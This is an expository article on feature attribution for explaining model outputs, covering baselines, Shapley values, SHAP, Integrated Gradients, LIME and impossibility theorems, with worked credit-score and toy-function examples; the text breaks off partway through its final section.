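# Explaining model decisions by breaking inputs into features, and when the breakdown means nothing

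## What it means to explain a decision by its parts

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a predictive model. A model here is any rule that takes an input and returns a number. It might return a credit score for a loan application, or the probability that a photograph shows a cat. A feature is one part of the input, such as the applicant's income or a single pixel of the photograph. A feature attribution assigns each feature a score representing how much it contributed to one output.

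Machine learning produces most of the models in question. A training program adjusts the model until its predictions fit a large collection of inputs paired with correct outputs. This procedure doesn't require that a person be able to follow how the model reaches a prediction. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that the demand for explanations arises because training rewards accurate prediction, while the people who live with the predictions care about more than accuracy. The later magazine version gives the example of a refused borrower, who may want to strengthen her next application or contest a false premise in the decision.

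Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, distinguishes interpretable models, which are designed to be easy to describe and alter, from explanation techniques, which people apply to models they cannot read directly. A short formula is an interpretable model, so it needs no special method. It is a good place to begin because readers can see directly how each input contributes to the result.

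### A credit score taken apart

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 600 + 2 × income (in thousands) − 15 × late payments

An applicant with an income of 40 and three late payments scores 635. The average applicant, with an income of 50 and one late payment, scores 685. The 50-point difference can be divided exactly into a part due to income and a part due to late payments.

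| Feature | Applicant | Average | Difference | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −10 | +2 | −20 |
| Late payments | 3 | 1 | +2 | −15 | −30 |
| Score | 635 | 685 | | | −50 |

The score splits cleanly by feature because the model is additive, meaning that it sums terms that each depend on one feature. Another late payment lowers the score by 15 points whatever the applicant earns.

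The comparison with the average applicant is a choice. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that some such comparison is needed because people who blame one thing for an outcome implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without it. The input that represents this absence is the baseline, and a different baseline gives different contributions. Against an imaginary applicant with no income and no late payments, who would score 600, our applicant's income contributes +80 and her late payments −45, for a total of +35. Her income counted against her in the first comparison but is the main point in her favour here, although the formula is the same. Both lists are correct, since the first compares her with typical applicants and the second with a blank form.

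Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, list the baselines in common use: a vector of zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, or an altered version of the input such as a blurred copy of a picture. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who reports a ranking of features should report the assumptions with it. In their notation a model f takes an input x with d features, the baseline is x′, and the attribution is a list φ₁, …, φ_d. Most additive methods aim to satisfy

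φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′),

a requirement with the name completeness. Both credit-score lists satisfy it, with −50 on each side in one case and +35 in the other.

An attribution describes the model, which may not represent the world accurately. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading the scores as causal effects, because that requires assumptions about where the data came from, and studies rarely state them. Lipton gives an example from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability, and cites interpretability as a reason. One input is the borrower's debt ratio, which a borrower can improve by asking for higher credit limits without changing how much she spends. An attribution would correctly credit the debt ratio for her better score, even though she is no more able to repay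 than before.

### Decomposability, and the trouble with feature 17

If the second row of the table is renamed from "late payments" to "feature 17", an anonymous coordinate in the lender's data, the arithmetic stays the same. The applicant has a 3 on feature 17, the average is 1, each unit lowers the score by 15 points, and the contribution is −30. But she can no longer see why her score is low. An applicant who hears that late payments lowered her score by 30 points can check her bank statements, and if two of the three turn out to be the bank's mistake, she can demand a correction and a score of 665. She can do nothing with feature 17. Lipton, writing about European proposals for a right to explanation, argued that a useful explanation must offer clear reasoning from falsifiable propositions and a natural way of contesting them, and the renamed table gives the applicant neither.

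The renaming destroyed something close to what Lipton calls decomposability. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation "admits an intuitive explanation". In a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, a node might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In a linear model, a parameter might represent the strength of association between a feature and the outcome. Lipton distinguishes decomposability from simulatability, which means a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time, and from algorithmic transparency, which means people understand the training procedure. He explicitly requires the inputs of a decomposable model to be individually interpretable. This rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, even if the formula that combines the features is simple.

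Later writers use "decomposable" more loosely. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's categories, takes decomposability to require that a person can analyse the components independently. For the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a model is decomposable if its output can be written as a sum or other combination of separate amounts, each due to one input or to several acting together. The survey distinguishes this from interpretability. The formula with feature 17 is fully decomposable in the survey's sense but fails Lipton's condition. Many disputes about whether a model "can be explained" arise from this difference, and here "decomposable" always has Lipton's meaning. "Feature" is also ambiguous. Here it always means a part of the input, but in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens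 inside a network, it refers to an internal unit of the model, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out.

Readable feature names only partly solve the problem. Lipton warned that a linear model's weights can look intuitive and still be fragile, because they depend on which other features the model includes. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

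The sign of a feature's weight can flip when another feature is added. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people have had the flu vaccine. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu; among the young, 2% and 4% do. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups. But when the groups are pooled, 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people fall ill against 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A linear model that sees only vaccination therefore gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points. With a feature for old age added, the weight on vaccination becomes −6 points. Both models are additive and have plainly named inputs, and an attribution computed from either would accurately reflect its weights. Still, a reader who took "vaccination: +1.2" as the vaccine's effect would be wrong, because the weight depends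 on which other features are in the model.

### Three requirements

The original credit-score explanation works because it meets three requirements: its scores account for the output, no part's share comes from arbitrarily dividing an effect that several parts produced jointly, and each part means something to the person reading it. An explanation can meet any two of these and fail the third.

An explanation can also fail to account for the output. Many early methods relied on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with a single input x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. For instance, x could be years with the same employer, and the output a bonus that stops growing after one year. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from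 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the gradient method gives x a score of zero. The explanation misses the entire effect, even though x has an obvious meaning and is the only feature that could have caused it. Sundararajan and colleagues say this also happens in practice, and leads gradients to concentrate on irrelevant parts of an image. They recommend checking for completeness, particularly when the output is used as a quantity, such as an insurance premium computed from a customer's credit features.

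Completeness is a weak check, though. A list that assigned all −50 points of the credit gap to income and none to late payments would also add up. In an additive model, we can reject that list by changing late payments alone, which moves the score by a fixed amount. When features interact, this test no longer gives a single answer. Suppose the lender deducts another 20 points from anyone who earns less than 45 and has more than two late payments. Our applicant now scores 615. Raising her income to the average would cancel the penalty, and so would reducing her late payments to the average. Because the penalty applies only to the combination, the rule doesn't determine how much of it is due to income.

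Established methods do divide such effects, but in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. A workshop that builds bicycles from frames and pairs of wheels follows this function. If it has one frame and three pairs of wheels, it can build one bicycle, against a baseline of no parts and no bicycles. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, assigns the whole bicycle to the frame, the part in short supply. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over the orders in which the parts could arrive, assigns half to the frame and half to the wheels. Both answers add up to one bicycle, and both features are easy to understand. Although Integrated Gradients was their own method, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

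Feature 17 fails only the remaining requirement, that a part mean something to the reader. Its score of −30 is exact, adds up with the rest, and is not made ambiguous by any interaction. Unlike the other two requirements, this one depends on who is reading, since the engineer who built feature 17 may know that it counts late payments. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposed the term "cognitive chunks" for the basic units of an explanation, and raised the question of whether these should be raw features or derived ones that an expert would recognise, such as "chair" for a collection of pixels. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) makes the practical point that even a regression can be impossible to understand if its features are. Finding out whether a part means anything to loan officers requires asking them, whereas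 a computer can verify that scores add up and a mathematician can show that a split is one of several defensible ones.

### Columns, pixels and tokens

The credit example has two features that someone named. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 features, because each of the 50,176 pixels has three numbers for red, green and blue. An attribution for one such image is a list of 150,528 scores. The list is too long to read, so software draws it as a heatmap, with colour over the picture marking the high scores.

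Text falls between the two. Software first cuts it into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and the network receives each token as a long list of numbers. Those numbers have no names, so the explanation normally gives the whole token one score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. They found that the model treated "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, as it should, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which is clearly a mistake worth fixing. These are a few chosen sentences rather than a test, but they show how readable parts can help people judge whether a model is using sensible evidence.

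The baseline also becomes harder to choose. An average applicant could at least exist. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture, which they regard as a natural absence of signal. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which they concede is not a valid input.

Engineers feed deep networks such raw material because the networks learn their own intermediate features from it during training, which saves labour and usually gives better predictions. Before deep learning, a typical vision system began with hand-written programs that extracted edges, textures and similar properties, and a comparatively simple model then worked from those. Lipton concluded that a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network, and that it loses decomposability as a result. The network starts from raw or lightly processed features, which he described as "intuitively meaningful",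 so it may do better than the linear model on this count.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) write that a key difficulty in explaining models is that most operate on features, such as pixel values, that do not correspond to concepts people easily understand. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) makes the same point and notes that people understand images through strokes and other units larger than pixels.

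It is easy to say what a pixel value measures, such as the amount of red at row 112, column 80, but it has no stable role. "Late payments" means the same thing for every applicant, whereas row 112, column 80 is part of an ear in one photograph and part of a sofa in the next. If a picture of a cat is shifted one pixel to the right, nearly every number moves to a different feature, although a viewer would see the same cat. Lipton is right that raw inputs are not mysterious in themselves, but Kim and colleagues have the stronger argument when it comes to explaining a decision, because a reason has to refer to something that carries over from one case to another.

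With a heatmap, the viewer has to supply the missing concept, and the picture may not show which one is right. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) considers a photograph of a red sports car that a model has tagged "positive". High scores across the bodywork would fit a model that responds to cars, to red, or to some regularity in the paintwork for which people have no word. Unlike Feature 17, which the applicant could not read, every pixel here is legible, but the pixels may still form a pattern that no person would recognise.

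## The mathematics of dividing an output among inputs

The first credit score divided exactly because no term in its formula involved two features at once. Every additive model has this form:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d),

where c is a constant and each g depends on one feature. Given a baseline x′, moving feature i from its baseline value to its actual value changes the output by gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ), whatever the other features are. That amount is the feature's contribution. In a linear model with weight wᵢ it equals wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is how two extra late payments at 15 points each came to −30. The functions can also be curves. A lender might add points for age up to 50 and take them away afterwards, and the division would be just as exact.

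The philosopher Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, calls additivity "a weak form of decomposability". In his account, linear models have the further advantage that the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so someone who sees the effect of a change at one point knows its effect at all others. A nonlinear additive model lacks that property, but people can still study it one feature at a time.

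### Any function as a sum of terms

Most models that need explaining are not additive. It is still possible to write any of them as a sum that begins with an additive part and then adds corrections for pairs of features, for triples, and so on:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x).

Statisticians call this expansion functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Hoeffding in 1948. Each term depends only on the features in its subscript and holds what remains after subtracting the terms for all smaller sets.

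In the simplest version, every feature takes either its actual value or its baseline value. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The term for S is then

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of features in S. Mathematicians know this as the Möbius transform, and game theorists call the terms Harsanyi dividends. For one feature the formula reduces to v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of changing that feature alone. For a pair it is v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), the joint effect minus the two separate effects.

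The lender's 20-point penalty for combining a low income with several late payments shows the formula at work.

| Features set to the applicant's values | Score v(S) | Term m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 685 |
| Income | 665 | −20 |
| Late payments | 655 | −30 |
| Both | 615 | −20 |

The last term is 615 − 665 − 655 + 685 = −20, which is the penalty. The two single-feature terms are the contributions from the original formula, so the expansion separates the additive part of the score from the part that comes from combining the two features.

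The list of terms can be too long to read, because there is one for every subset of features, and d features can need 2^d terms. With 20 features, that makes 1,048,576 terms, made up of a constant, 20 terms for single features, 190 for pairs, and 1,048,365 for larger groups.

Many of those terms may be close to zero. Ferrere and colleagues tested several datasets and types of model, and found that single-feature and pairwise terms often captured most of the variance in the output. This suggests that these simpler terms can often give a good general picture of a model. They are less reliable for explaining a particular refusal, because a rare combination of five features can determine one applicant's result while adding almost nothing to the variance across all applicants.

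Functional ANOVA usually replaces the single baseline with an average over the population. If the features are statistically independent, the terms are uncorrelated, and the variance of the output is the sum of their variances. Real features such as income and rent are rarely independent. Stone in 1994 and Hooker in 2007 showed how to keep the decomposition unique for dependent features by requiring each term to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. Ferrere and colleagues added an explicit formula for the spaces in which those terms lie. Their theorem covers continuous features on a bounded range and assumes that the probability density stays above some positive minimum for every combination of values, so it doesn't cover data in which one column copies another.

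### The Shapley value

Giving each feature a single score requires assigning the joint terms to individual features. In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for sharing a group's gains among its members. Applied to a model, the rule gives each feature a score equal to the change in output when that feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value, averaged over all orders in which the features can be changed one at a time.

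If the applicant's income changes first, the score falls by 20, and her late payments then take off 50, including the penalty. If late payments change first, they take off 30 and income takes off 40. The averages are −30 for income and −40 for late payments, which add up to the full gap of −70. In general,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i.

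The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The same number has a second formula, which explains more:

φᵢ = Σ m(S) / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

Each term of the expansion is split equally among its features. The two features in the 20-point penalty take 10 points each, and a three-feature term would be split in thirds. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes this as weighting each interaction in inverse proportion to its order, the number of features in it.

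Shapley derived the rule from four axioms. Efficiency is the game-theory name for completeness. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that have the same effect whichever others have already changed. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes v. Under linearity, adding two games adds their scores, so the scores for the average of two models are the averages of their scores.

The four axioms allow only one way to divide the output. Linearity lets us divide each term m(S) separately, where m(S) appears only when all the features in S have changed. Features outside S get nothing by the dummy axiom. Those inside get equal shares by symmetry, and the shares add up to m(S) by efficiency, so each is m(S)/|S|.

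### Four functions under the same rule

A smaller example, a model with two yes-or-no features written as 1 and 0, shows how equal sharing affects the explanation. The input is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0). The model computes one of four functions: AND, which is 1 when both features are 1; OR, which is 1 when at least one is; the average of the two features; or exclusive-or, which is 1 when the features differ.

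| Function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | m({1}) | m({2}) | m({1,2}) | Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½, ½ |
| Average | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½, ½ |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0, 0 |

AND, OR and the average all give each feature a score of one half, but changing one feature affects their outputs differently. Someone who wants to bring the output down from 1 to 0 has to change one feature under AND and both under OR. Under the average, changing one feature lowers the output halfway. She can't tell from the scores which of these situations she is in.

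Exclusive-or is worse, because both features score 0 even though changing either one would flip the output. A reader would naturally conclude that neither feature matters. Each feature contributes +1 when it changes first and −1 when it changes second, and these average to 0.

Any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable features alike must return the scores in the table, whether or not it averages over orders. This is because the output rises by 1 from baseline to input in the first three functions and by 0 in the last, and the two features play the same role in all four. The interaction terms do distinguish the four functions: +1 for AND, where each feature needs the other; −1 for OR, where each makes the other redundant; 0 for the average; and −2 for exclusive-or, where the second change cancels the gain from the first instead of adding its own.

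The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline for AND is (1,0) instead of (0,0), the first feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, so its score is 0. Changing the second feature raises the output from 0 to 1, so its score is 1. The baseline also affects how the lender's penalty is divided. If the baseline is a borrower with an income of 50 and three late payments, our applicant's income receives all 20 points of the penalty, because both people have the same number of late payments.

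Whether an effect counts as joint or separate depends on the baseline. When a product x₁x₂ is expanded around a baseline (b₁, b₂), the single-feature terms are b₂(x₁ − b₁) and b₁(x₂ − b₂), and the interaction is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). Suppose a shop sells 4 items at a price of 3 and takes in 12. Compared with no sales at a price of zero, all 12 is interaction. Compared with last week's 3 items at a price of 2, the increase of 6 consists of 3 from the change in price, 2 from the change in quantity and 1 from their interaction.

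Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. If a refused borrower wants to know what she could change, the lender can set the baseline's age to her own, so that age contributes nothing and only things within her power get credit. But a careless baseline can make the contributions meaningless. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against the common choice of setting every feature to zero, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. With that baseline, a man's sex gets a contribution if the model codes men as 1 and women as 0, but none if the codes are reversed. With the population mean as the baseline, the contribution is the same under both codes.

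### SHAP and two ways to remove a feature

In Shapley's games a player can be absent, but a model trained on ten features cannot run on nine. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which made Shapley values popular in machine learning, handles missing features with a method called SHAP. SHAP defines v(S) as the average output among inputs that share the known values of the features in S. This conditional version is hard to compute, so the paper also proposed a shortcut, the marginal version, which assumes the features are independent. It keeps the known values and fills in the others from the general population. When features are dependent, the marginal version measures something different from the conditional one.

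Suppose a lender's data have one column for owning a home and one for paying property tax. Half of all applicants have a 1 in both columns, and the other half have a 0 in both. The model gives one point for owning a home and does not use the tax column. For an applicant with a 1 in both columns, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the difference to divide between the columns is half a point.

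In the marginal version, learning that she pays property tax doesn't change the expected output, because the model never uses that fact. The home gets ½ and the tax gets 0. In the conditional version, learning that she pays the tax reveals that she owns a home, which raises the expected output from ½ to 1. Whichever fact is learned first is credited with the whole increase, so averaging over the two orders gives each fact ¼.

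Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional result because it could lead an auditor to wrongly accuse a model of using a forbidden feature. They found this problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, built from data on 442 patients. The conditional method gave non-zero scores to seven of the model's ten features that had no effect on the prediction. They also point to a problem with sparse data. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the dataset, knowing any one of them narrows the comparison group to that patient alone. The first feature in each order then receives the entire difference, and all ten end up with equal scores. Smoothing the data eases this, but the scores then depend on the amount of smoothing.

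The marginal version also has a weakness. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that it breaks the links between features, so it runs the model on combinations that the data rarely or never contain. In this example, that would be a homeowner who pays no property tax. A complicated model may behave oddly on such inputs, and that behavior affects the scores.

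The choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which entries a lender's formula used needs the marginal version. The conditional version describes what someone could learn about the output from each fact before knowing the others. If a report labels its numbers only as "SHAP values", readers can't tell which version it contains.

Filling in missing features from the population amounts to using many baselines. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that the result equals the average of the Shapley scores computed for each baseline separately. Using all four possible inputs as equally weighted baselines gives each feature a score of ⅜ for AND, ⅛ for OR, ¼ for the average and −¼ for exclusive-or. Averaging over baselines therefore distinguishes the four functions above, but it doesn't remove the underlying ambiguity, because the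 additive model 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.5 also gives each feature ⅜ and has the same output at (1,1) and the same average output as AND.

### Integrated Gradients

For a neural network with thousands of features, going through all the subsets is out of the question. Integrated Gradients replaces them with one straight path. The method of Sundararajan and colleagues gradually blends the baseline into the input, measures the gradient at each stage, and multiplies the average gradient for a feature by the distance that feature has travelled:

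φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's input moves from the baseline to the actual input. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the small changes in output along the path gives the total change. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores don't add up to the total change, they recommend using more steps.

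The path passes through values such as (0.3, 0.3) that a truth table doesn't cover, so we write the four functions as polynomials. AND is x₁x₂, OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the average is (x₁ + x₂)/2, and exclusive-or is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Both features equal α along the path, so the gradient for the first feature is α for AND, 1 − α for OR, ½ for the average, and 1 − 2α for exclusive-or. Averaging these over α from 0 to 1 gives ½, ½, ½ and 0, the same as the Shapley scores. For exclusive-or, the gradient falls from +1 to −1, so the positive and negative contributions cancel along the path instead of between orders.

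The agreement depends on the choice of polynomials. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the method divides credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, it gives 100/101 of the credit to the first feature and 1/101 to the second. On inputs of 0 and 1, this function is identical to AND. Two models that agree on every input they will ever receive can therefore get very different explanations, because the method also uses values in between. Another natural form of OR is the larger of x₁ and x₂, for which the method gives no answer on this path because the gradient doesn't exist where the two are equal.

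For features that really are continuous, sensitivity to the path can be an advantage. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the cube of x₁ + x₂ at the input (5,1), where the output is 216, with a baseline of (0,0). Integrated Gradients assigns 180 and 36, the same 5-to-1 ratio as the inputs. The Shapley value assigns 170 and 46, because it gives each feature its separate effect, 125 and 1, and divides the remaining 90 equally. If the features are two deposits into one account, the 5-to-1 split seems fairer.

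### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one input with a simpler model. It first divides the input into units that a person can recognise. For a text these may be whole words, and for a picture they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then makes many copies of the input with some units missing and runs the original model on each. It fits a small linear model that predicts the output from which units were present, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. According to Lundberg and Lee, LIME replaces a missing superpixel with the average colour of its neighbours, so LIME has a baseline too, although users may not notice that they have chosen one.

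With two features there are only four copies, so the fit can be done by hand. Suppose the unaltered input has weight 1, the two copies with one feature missing have weight ½, and the copy with both missing has weight ¼. Ordinary weighted least squares then gives each feature a score of m({i}) plus two thirds of the interaction term. Each feature's score is ⅔ for AND, ⅓ for OR, ½ for the average and −⅓ for exclusive-or. If all four copies had equal weights, each feature would get half of the interaction term, and the scores would match the Shapley values.

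The unequal weights distinguish the four functions but violate completeness, since AND's scores add up to 4/3 while the output rises by only 1. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for setting such weights by rule of thumb. They derived the weights that make the regression return Shapley values exactly. These weights are infinite for the complete and empty inputs, which forces the fitted model to match the original on both. Their Kernel SHAP method runs this regression on a sample of subsets to avoid running the model on all 2^d.

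LIME's units, such as words or image patches, make its explanations easier to read, but they may have no counterpart in the model, which receives tokens or pixel values. A high score for a superpixel covering a dog's ear doesn't show which pixels inside it mattered, because LIME always removes them together.

The credit a piece of text receives also depends on how the input is divided into units. If a model outputs 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley score of ⅓. If the first two words are treated as a single phrase, there are only two units, and each scores ½. Neither division is a mistake, but the combined credit for the first two words falls from ⅔ to ½.

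### The case for these scores

Defenders of feature attribution can accept all these examples and still argue that the methods serve their purpose. People often need a short list, which has to compress the joint effects somehow. The axioms make the rule public and prevent the explainer from choosing whichever division looks best. Without symmetry, for instance, a lender could always change income first in the calculation and assign every joint effect to late payments.

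Lundberg and Lee claimed that their version of the uniqueness theorem didn't need symmetry, but Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. A method that always adds features in one fixed order meets the three stated conditions, and for AND it gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. The theorem holds if symmetry is restored as a condition.

A more serious limit is that Shapley's theorem takes v as given, but somebody has to construct v from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi identify several incompatible ways to do this and conclude that the uniqueness result is therefore "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one of them. They instead propose axioms about the model itself. Only the Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfies one set of these axioms, which includes demand monotonicity: if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must never lower its score. If that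 axiom is replaced with proportionality, which requires scores in proportion to the inputs when the output depends only on their sum, only Integrated Gradients satisfies the set. No method can satisfy both sets, because the two methods give different scores for the cube.

The original proof that Integrated Gradients was the only suitable method also had gaps, and other researchers published counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove uniqueness again with extra conditions, such as requiring that switching a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change the scores. They still doubt that a single best attribution method exists. The answer is therefore unique only after someone has chosen the axioms, the baseline and what it means for a feature to be missing.

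The other main defence is that the methods are correct in easy cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite proofs that SHAP recovers the terms of an additive model and LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear one. They call these results reassuring sanity checks, but their theorems about complex models are much less favourable. The SHAP guarantee holds only for the marginal version or a fixed baseline, because the homeowner model is additive and the conditional version gave half the credit to a column the model does not use.

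### One framework for many methods

Fumagalli and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) show that a large family of explanation methods differ in just two choices. The first is whether to fill in missing features from a fixed baseline, the marginal distribution or the conditional distribution. The second is how much of the interaction terms to include in a feature's score. A pure effect includes none, a full effect includes every interaction involving the feature, and a partial effect, such as the Shapley value, includes a share of each.

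For the first feature in the four-function example, with the baseline (0,0), the results are:

| Function | Pure: change it first | Partial: Shapley value | Full: change it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| OR | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Occlusion, a popular technique that covers part of a picture and measures how far the output drops, gives the full effect. It would therefore give a feature a high score under AND and zero under OR, where the other feature is enough by itself. Occlusion and SHAP can disagree without either being broken. Once the baseline is fixed, the pure and full effects require only two runs of the model each, whereas the exact Shapley value can require all 2^d. Together, the two effects distinguish the four functions, which the Shapley value alone does not.

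The same discrepancy occurs in real models as well as toy functions. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but", which marks the turn from criticism to praise, had a negative pure effect but a positive Shapley value because of its strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". In a model of Californian house prices, a district's median income had almost no effect by itself on the variance of the predictions, but a large one in combination with latitude and longitude. These are single demonstrations, so they don't establish how often a one-number score misleads.

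LIME's distance weights don't fit the framework completely, and gradient methods can divide the interaction terms more finely than it allows, as the 100-to-1 example showed.

Other papers rely on the same link between interactions and scores. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (2025) describes the Möbius transform as defining the interactions and the Shapley value as projecting them back onto single parts, and extends both to functions that return several numbers. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through the function x₁ + I, where I is an interaction between two features. The expansion gives x₁ for the first feature, 0 for the second and I for the pair. The Shapley scores, x₁ + I/2 and I/2, would hide the fact that the second feature has no effect alone.

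One remedy is to report some of the interactions along with the single scores. Methods that do this must stop at some group size. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026), a study of models that predict the time until an event, explains that Shapley interactions recover the pure terms of the expansion exactly when they are calculated for all group sizes. If the calculation stops at pairs, the scores for pairs and single features also include the terms for triples and larger groups, so a pairwise score can have the same defect as a single-feature score.

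## Proofs about what feature scores cannot tell

The Shapley value splits the lender's 20-point penalty equally between income and late payments, although the lender's rule deducts either all 20 points or none. Biologists faced the same problem in working out how much of an organism's form came from its genes and how much from its environment.

The geneticist Lewontin (1974), in *Annotation: the analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, compared two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure their contributions by counting, and comparing the volumes of brick and mortar would be absurd. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, nobody can assign amounts to the causes of a single event.

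He was criticising the use of analysis of variance, which divides up the variation in height across a population, not the height of a single plant. Its results depend on which plants are in the population, even when seed and soil have the same effects on every plant. Suppose one type of seed grows 10 cm taller than another, and rich soil adds 10 cm to either. In a field with equal numbers of both types, where 90% of each type grow in rich soil, seed type accounts for 74% of the variance in height. In a field where 90% of the plants are the taller type and half of each type grow in rich soil, seed type accounts for 26%.

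The philosopher Elliott Sober refined the argument in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). He distinguished how much each cause contributed to an outcome from how much difference it made. Contributions depend only on the process that produced that outcome, and they exist when each cause adds its own amount of the same quantity, as gravity and an electric force each add to a particle's acceleration. How much difference a cause made depends on which other cases are used for comparison.

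Feature attributions are comparisons of this kind, because they measure an output against a baseline. For the additive credit score they are also contributions, since each feature adds its own points. The penalty, like the wall that needs both men, depends on features acting together, so it can't be divided into separate contributions.

Information theory has the same problem with synergy, which is information that two sources provide only in combination. Suppose we toss two fair coins and record whether both land heads. The record contains 0.81 bits of information. Each coin alone provides 0.31 bits of it, and the two together provide all 0.81. Separating the shared information that both coins provide, the information unique to each, and the synergy requires finding four unknown amounts from only three measurements. We can calculate that the synergy exceeds the shared information by 0.19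 bits, but finding either amount requires an additional definition.

### Scores and the model's behaviour nearby

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer questions about how a model behaves, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a refused borrower or whether a diagnostic model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. This limits the use of the scores as clues to the model's behavior, even for someone who accepts that the split is partly arbitrary.

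The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Here, a method is linear if it gives each feature in an additive model the score that the feature's own term would get if that term were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the usual marginal version of SHAP meet both conditions.

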